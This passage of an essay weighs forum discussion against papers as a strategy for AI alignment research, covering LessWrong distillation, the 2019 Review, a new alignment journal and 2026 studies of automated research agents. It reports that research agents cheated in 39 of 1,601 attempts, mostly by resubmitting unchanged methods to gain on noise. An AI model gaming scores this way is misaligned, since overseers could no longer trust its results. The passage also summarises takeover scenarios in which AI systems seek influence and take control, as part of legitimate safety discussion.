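Despite the objection, the critic thought forum participation was the better strategy for AI alignment, because the field felt "more ideas-bottlenecked than paper-bottlenecked". Another commenter suggested in 2019 that this might be because many safety ideas were ahead of the technology. The commenter thought building systems to test ideas would be better than discussing them, but nobody knew how to build the tests yet. By 2026 researchers could test many such ideas, and AI agents could do much of the testing.

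In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (giving way to a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score combined several benchmarks, and a method had to improve every one of them to score above zero. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for the same benchmarks, but they could not revise their ideas after a test.

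The 30 human proposals show how well experienced people do without feedback from experiments. They covered seven of the ten failures. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was unequal, because the agents could iterate and their result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. But the advantage of iterating is much of what the critic had in mind in 2019.

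More ideas didn't obviously help the agents. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Scores kept rising while the variety of methods stayed flat or fell slightly, so most of the gains seem to have come from refining familiar approaches, and research on failures like these is no longer short of ideas.

To guard against HARKing, Chen and colleagues also required each agent to describe its method in a short paper before training, and the system froze the text before any result came in. Monitoring still caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, which can raise a score only by luck, through the noise that the critic's model left out.

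The agents had a forum where they posted results and code for one another. In a test on sycophancy, they achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement with the forum and 17.1% without it. Removing the literature review that normally began the work lowered the share from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the comparisons are only suggestive, but they fit Maxwell's view that forums and scholarship are both worth having. However, the agents used their forum to share experimental results, so its benefit doesn't show that debate can replace experiments.

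A benchmark can measure the failures discussed so far, but much alignment research has no such test, and researchers must judge which proposals deserve months of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examines how well they make these judgments. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers scoring each group of three proposals. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other pair agreed only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance.

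Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, which stood at 49% afterwards. But on judgements in which researchers reported strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after. Baig and colleagues found that averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so discussion seems to have added something that pooling opinions did not. The 68% rests on only about 60 comparisons. It also measures only agreement, since nobody carried out the projects to see which researchers were right.

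Baig and colleagues had an AI model sort 129 disagreements between researchers by their main cause. In 37%, somebody had misread the proposal or didn't know of earlier work, the text was confusing, or it was unclear how well the proposal answered its question. Talking can clear up problems like these. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and only an experiment is likely to settle those. In 21%, they gave different weights to importance, novelty and ease of completion, and neither data nor discussion will necessarily resolve those differences. The researchers talked privately with an assigned partner, so a public thread might well do worse.

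Proposals are now easy to get. In a blind trial, Baig and colleagues picked two machine-written proposals out of 40 and entered them in the selection round for a research fellowship. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a machine had written them. AI models were less good at choosing between proposals than at writing them. Given 92 pairs of proposals, the best model tested picked the one researchers preferred 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The model picked the preferred proposal 69% of the time when the two proposals answered different questions, so the gap may not last.

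Models already do better than experts where experiments return a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared how efficiently models and people design and interpret experiments on eight AI development tasks. The best model reached the same score as the best human attempts with less than half the computing, although the margin of error was wide. This advantage doesn't help with a problem that nobody has learned to score. Chen and colleagues list new and rare alignment failures among the cases where their agents would have no benchmark. Somebody has to notice such a failure and think of a way to measure it, and a person can begin both in a forum comment.

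## Whether others can use what a discussion produces

The critic's other objection to forum participation is that few people can use the result. If two researchers argue in a thread for a month and end up agreeing on the right answer, anyone else who wants that answer has to read a long transcript, including misunderstandings and points that both sides later dropped. A paper gives the whole field a short, clear account.

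The critic expected people to reply that academic papers are incomprehensible. The critic agreed that they are to outsiders, but wrote that people in the field often find them relatively easy to read. In the critic's own area, papers were usually much better than blog posts at providing the information the critic wanted. The critic considered it ideal to read the blog post first and then the paper.

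### What threads and papers leave behind

Dai answered that people are free to distill a thread, or rewrite it as a clear account for later readers. He thought that if they do too little of this, that is a separate problem from whether more researchers should comment. He also doubted that papers are better at showing how people resolve disagreements. Most such discussions don't make publishable papers, so most disagreements between traditional researchers are either resolved without a public record or never resolved.

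The critic agreed that people could distil threads but said that in practice they don't. A paper may not show how two people came to agree, but if new evidence settled their disagreement, the paper usually contains the answer. If they settled it by talking, there is no paper, but the critic thought this was rare, at least in computer science.

When Dai and Mallah discussed decision theory in 2001, they had only arguments to offer each other, and we can follow their exchange because the mailing list was public. But those messages mainly help someone tracing the history of UDT. A student who wants to understand the theory should start with Dai's 2009 post, which distills ideas from several people. Dai's strategy includes writing such posts, so the objection that others can't easily use what a discussion produces applies mostly to researchers who comment and never write anything up.

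Another LessWrong user also gives some support to Dai's second answer, reporting that they often see private documents "full of nuanced discussion which will never see the light of day". For many conversations, the realistic alternative to a messy public thread is a private one that nobody else can read.

None of this refutes Dai's claim in *Forum participation as a research strategy* about individual researchers. It matters more for his suggestion that organisations pay people to comment, because a funder presumably wants results that other researchers can use, not just a better-informed commenter.

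### LessWrong's attempts at distillation

A member of the LessWrong team replied to Dai that the team expected to make "some serious effort" over the coming year to encourage distillation and make it easier. One reader set a calendar reminder to check and later reported that little seemed to have come of it.

The team disagreed in part. One member had experimented with interfaces for distilling comment threads directly, but all of them were "too clunky and messy". The team was now trying less direct methods, including edited transcripts, organised debates and a tagging system that it hoped would grow into a wiki with definitions and summaries. The reader didn't think transcripts and debates were the same as distilled comment threads, since a talk isn't a discussion and debaters have little time to consider their answers. The member who had made the original prediction admitted that the tools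 for distilling comments hadn't appeared, but said the team had worked hard on distillation in general.

During this exchange, a team member remembered that Ben Pace, a colleague, had spent some hours distilling several discussions but had not published the results. Pace then published his distillation of "What failure looks like", a 2019 post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The post describes two ways AI could lead to catastrophe. In one, society optimises for things it can measure, such as economic growth and reported satisfaction, and gradually loses track of what is really happening. In the other, training produces systems that seek influence and eventually take control.

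The distillation summarises the post and reduces the comments to a handful of points, crediting the people who discussed them. Dai's comments contributed to at least two. One is that Christiano's list is incomplete, because people might also destroy civilisation with AI weapons or, through confusion about ethics, use AI to build a future of little value. Another concerns how several powerful AI systems might cooperate or fight. Readers of the distillation get these points without having to search the thread.

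Pace thought he had done "an okay job" and expected most of his errors to be in places where he had made the original more concrete. A reader asked whether to respond under the distillation or the original post. Responding under the distillation would split the discussion, and somebody might then have to distil the new comments too. Pace would have liked the page to become something like a wiki that anyone could edit.

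In late 2021 MIRI published logs of debates between Yudkowsky and other researchers. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who commented on Yudkowsky's debate with Richard Ngo, suspected that it needed "a strong distillation step" to become coherent and publishable. The published logs include summaries by participants, and Shah revised his for a newsletter on alignment research.

These cases show that people can distil a discussion if they are willing to put in the time, but the work mostly benefits others. Dai can tell researchers to comment for their own benefit, but a person who has followed a long argument already knows how it ended and gains less by writing it up. One commenter suggested giving the job to newcomers, who would gain skills and a reputation. Experienced researchers could point out which conversations were worth summarizing, then comment on the draft and promote the result. A language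 model can now draft such a summary very quickly, which makes this plan less work, but someone who understands the thread still has to check for the kind of error Pace worried about.

### The 2019 Review

LessWrong's annual review is partly meant to supply this missing incentive. *The LessWrong 2019 Review*, the announcement of 1 December 2020, gives three aims: to improve the rewards and feedback for authors, to produce a curated book, and to establish what the community thinks of the year's most important posts. The organisers waited a year so people could judge the posts after the initial excitement had passed. They also wanted to reduce "research debt", the difficulty that builds up for later readers when nobody explains new ideas properly.

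In the first two weeks, users who had registered before 2019 could nominate posts. For the next month, any user could review a post with at least two nominations. Users who had registered before 2019 then had two weeks to vote, and a post needed at least one review to appear on the ballot.

Each voter had 500 points. The first vote for or against a post took one point, the second took two more, the third took three more, and so on, so n votes took n(n+1)/2 points. Ten votes for a single post therefore took 55 points, as many as one vote each for 55 posts, and nobody could cast more than 31 votes for any one post. This system lets voters show how strongly they feel, but strong support takes many points.

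One reader doubted that the Review would do much about research debt, because tidying up a post isn't the same as distilling it. An organiser replied that they mainly hoped to identify good ideas that were poorly explained and encourage other people to explain them better. The first Review, a year earlier, had produced only modest results. A team member counted at least three people who had substantially rewritten their posts, two of whom worked for LessWrong. Another reader thought rewriting was the wrong approach, since textbooks aren't edited versions of old papers.

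The Review also has a limit that matters for Dai's strategy: users nominate posts, so a valuable comment isn't eligible until somebody turns it into a post. The few records of discussions that qualified had mixed results. "Excerpts from a larger discussion about simulacra", which grew out of an email exchange, came 37th. A partial summary of a debate between LessWrong users came about 100th. A debate between well-known AI researchers over whether AI systems would seek power came last. One reviewer thought it lacked formal grounding and hadn't changed many minds.

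In *Zvi's 2019 Reviews*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he valued one post that came from conversations he had joined, but couldn't tell whether people who weren't involved would get anything out of it. Three posts are too few to establish a pattern, and readers may have disliked the arguments more than the format. Still, the results give Dai little reason to think that a transcript or partial summary is enough.

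### How Dai's post did

Dai's own post did well in the vote. Eighty-eight people voted on 116 posts, and the organisers gave most weight to the 61 voters with at least 1,000 karma. Among those voters, the post tied with three others for places 29 to 32.

Dai's essay also appears in *The Engines of Cognition*, in the volume on modularity. *Book Launch* (2021) announced the book, a set of four small volumes that LessWrong describes as its best essays from 2019. The team made the final selection and didn't strictly follow the rankings, leaving out the tenth-placed post but including one that tied for 79th. The book reached at least one reader outside the forum, the computer scientist William Gasarch, who had already reviewed the forum's previous collection. His *Review of The Engines of Cognition* describes the essays as chosen "by the readers in some fashion", which leaves the selection process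 a little unclear.

The vote is weak evidence that Dai is right about forum participation, for the same reason that the testimonials from regular users are. Established members' votes counted most, and researchers who tried commenting and gave up had little part in the result. Regular users also have an obvious reason to like a post that tells them their habit is a productive form of research.

It also isn't clear what the voters were rewarding. One participant was "genuinely unsure" whether to reward posts that people agreed with, posts that would be valuable to read now, or posts that had proved useful. Of two one-line endorsements under Dai's post, which may be its nominations, one calls it a key piece of how to build a modern institution of intellectual progress and the other calls it important. Neither mentions a researcher who took the advice and did better work.

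The vote result is more informative than the post's karma. The organisers found little correlation between karma and the final vote in either of the first two years, which suggests that voters were not just repeating their first reactions. After more than a year, experienced users still thought the post was worth some of their limited points. This supports the modest claim that regulars found it useful or important, but testing the method would require following researchers who changed how much they commented.

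A discussion below the voting results is better evidence of what a forum can do. It concerned "Thoughts on Human Models", a post about the risks of building AI systems that model people. The post had ranked about 76th, although a colleague of one of its authors considered it one of the five or so most important LessWrong posts on AI safety in five years. The colleague hadn't written a review, partly for lack of time and partly because they weren't an alignment researcher and thought their opinion probably wouldn't carry much weight.

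One of the post's authors then debated it with a sceptic and realised that the text had "probably failed to communicate my true reason". The author explained that safe reasoning about people is very hard to separate from dangerous reasoning about people, and that it may be easier to restrict a powerful system to subjects such as transistor design and watch for any reasoning about people at all. The sceptic's questions drew out this better version of the argument, but it is in the comments on a voting announcement, where few people interested in the subject would think to look.

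### The case for papers

In 2023 LessWrong users debated whether alignment researchers should publish more in peer-reviewed venues. One participant, who writes for both forums and peer-reviewed venues, thought researchers put too little effort into clarity. In this participant's view, they write "sub-par forum posts" when clearer posts would take much less extra work to turn into papers. They can also convince themselves that they are making progress when academic reviewers would quickly see that the work is incompletely thought out or repeats something the researchers hadn't read. The participant worried that many forum users had never written a peer-reviewed paper and so had never developed the skills to do it.

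That last point casts doubt on Dai's claim about individuals as well as on the usefulness of threads to others. Commenting gives researchers practice in explaining ideas to people who read the same forum. It may teach them much less about writing for strangers who don't know the jargon, can't ask questions and need to see how the work relates to existing literature.

Those who preferred posts mostly talked about time. One argued that many conference papers aren't widely read or cited, while blog posts take "absurdly less time". A researcher who wants something formal to cite can put a paper online without waiting for peer review. Another, who had just moved from neuroscience to publishing on LessWrong, called the wait "an insane slowdown" and pointed out that experts discuss journal articles in private but blog posts in public. In a similar discussion, someone replied that many widely shared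 machine learning papers that skip peer review are really bad. Their authors have an incentive to exaggerate the findings so that people share them on social media.

Maxwell had earlier made a different argument for forums, based on how many people read them. He wrote that virtually nobody reads most academic publications, whereas he kept meeting people who knew his forum posts and comments. One man from the Czech Republic told him he had probably read more words by Maxwell than by the philosopher William MacAskill. Maxwell suspected that an online following brings more total influence than an academic career, but of a different kind, since people may be less likely to cite the work years later. He met these people through the same communities, so his anecdotes don't show that the work reaches other fields.

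A forum is probably the better source for what the field is discussing this month, but a good paper is better for a settled result from five years ago. The main disadvantage of papers is the effort of writing and reviewing them, which a new journal is trying to reduce.

### The Alignment Journal

In March 2026, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel's *An Alignment Journal: Coming Soon* announced a journal for research that needs more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine learning conference. They argue that forums are faster than existing venues but generally don't certify quality, and that fashion can determine which work gets attention. The journal will initially focus on conceptual and theoretical research, including the theory of agents, the area UDT belongs to.

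MacKinlay and Riedel plan to pay reviewers, credit them publicly, and have a reviewer of each accepted paper write an abstract for readers, explaining who the paper is for, what it contributes and where it is weak. They prefer this to a simple decision to accept or reject, or to an "undigested public transcript" of the reviewers' discussion. In 2019, the critic had made almost the same complaint about forum threads. According to *An Alignment Journal: Features and Policies*, one purpose of the journal is to make the best results "legible" to outsiders, including funders and researchers in neighbouring fields.

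Software will do some of the routine work, such as finding possible reviewers, flagging errors that a machine can check and comparing reviewers' comments with the paper. An AI system may also write a report, but reviewers will see it only after submitting their own first report, so that it doesn't anchor their judgement. The eventual goal is to publish about a month after submission.

The journal may still have trouble with some of the work that forums handle best. One reader asked whether it would accept very speculative philosophy, in which the ideas aren't yet clear even to the people writing about them. An organiser replied that even a slight reputation for softness could hurt a new technical journal, and that it would need an editor competent to judge such work. They also saw no point in a journal that excluded the research that matters, and invited people to collect examples. The reader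 suggested Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, a close relative of UDT.

When MacKinlay and Riedel announced the journal, they expected to take submissions in April 2026 at the earliest, and Riedel wrote that it had funding for its first year. They acknowledged that it could waste researchers' time or become a bottleneck where people chase status. The journal plans to pay someone to explain a result to readers who weren't in the discussion, which addresses the reason so few people distil threads. But it reviews papers, so a researcher whose best idea is in a comment will still have to write it up first.
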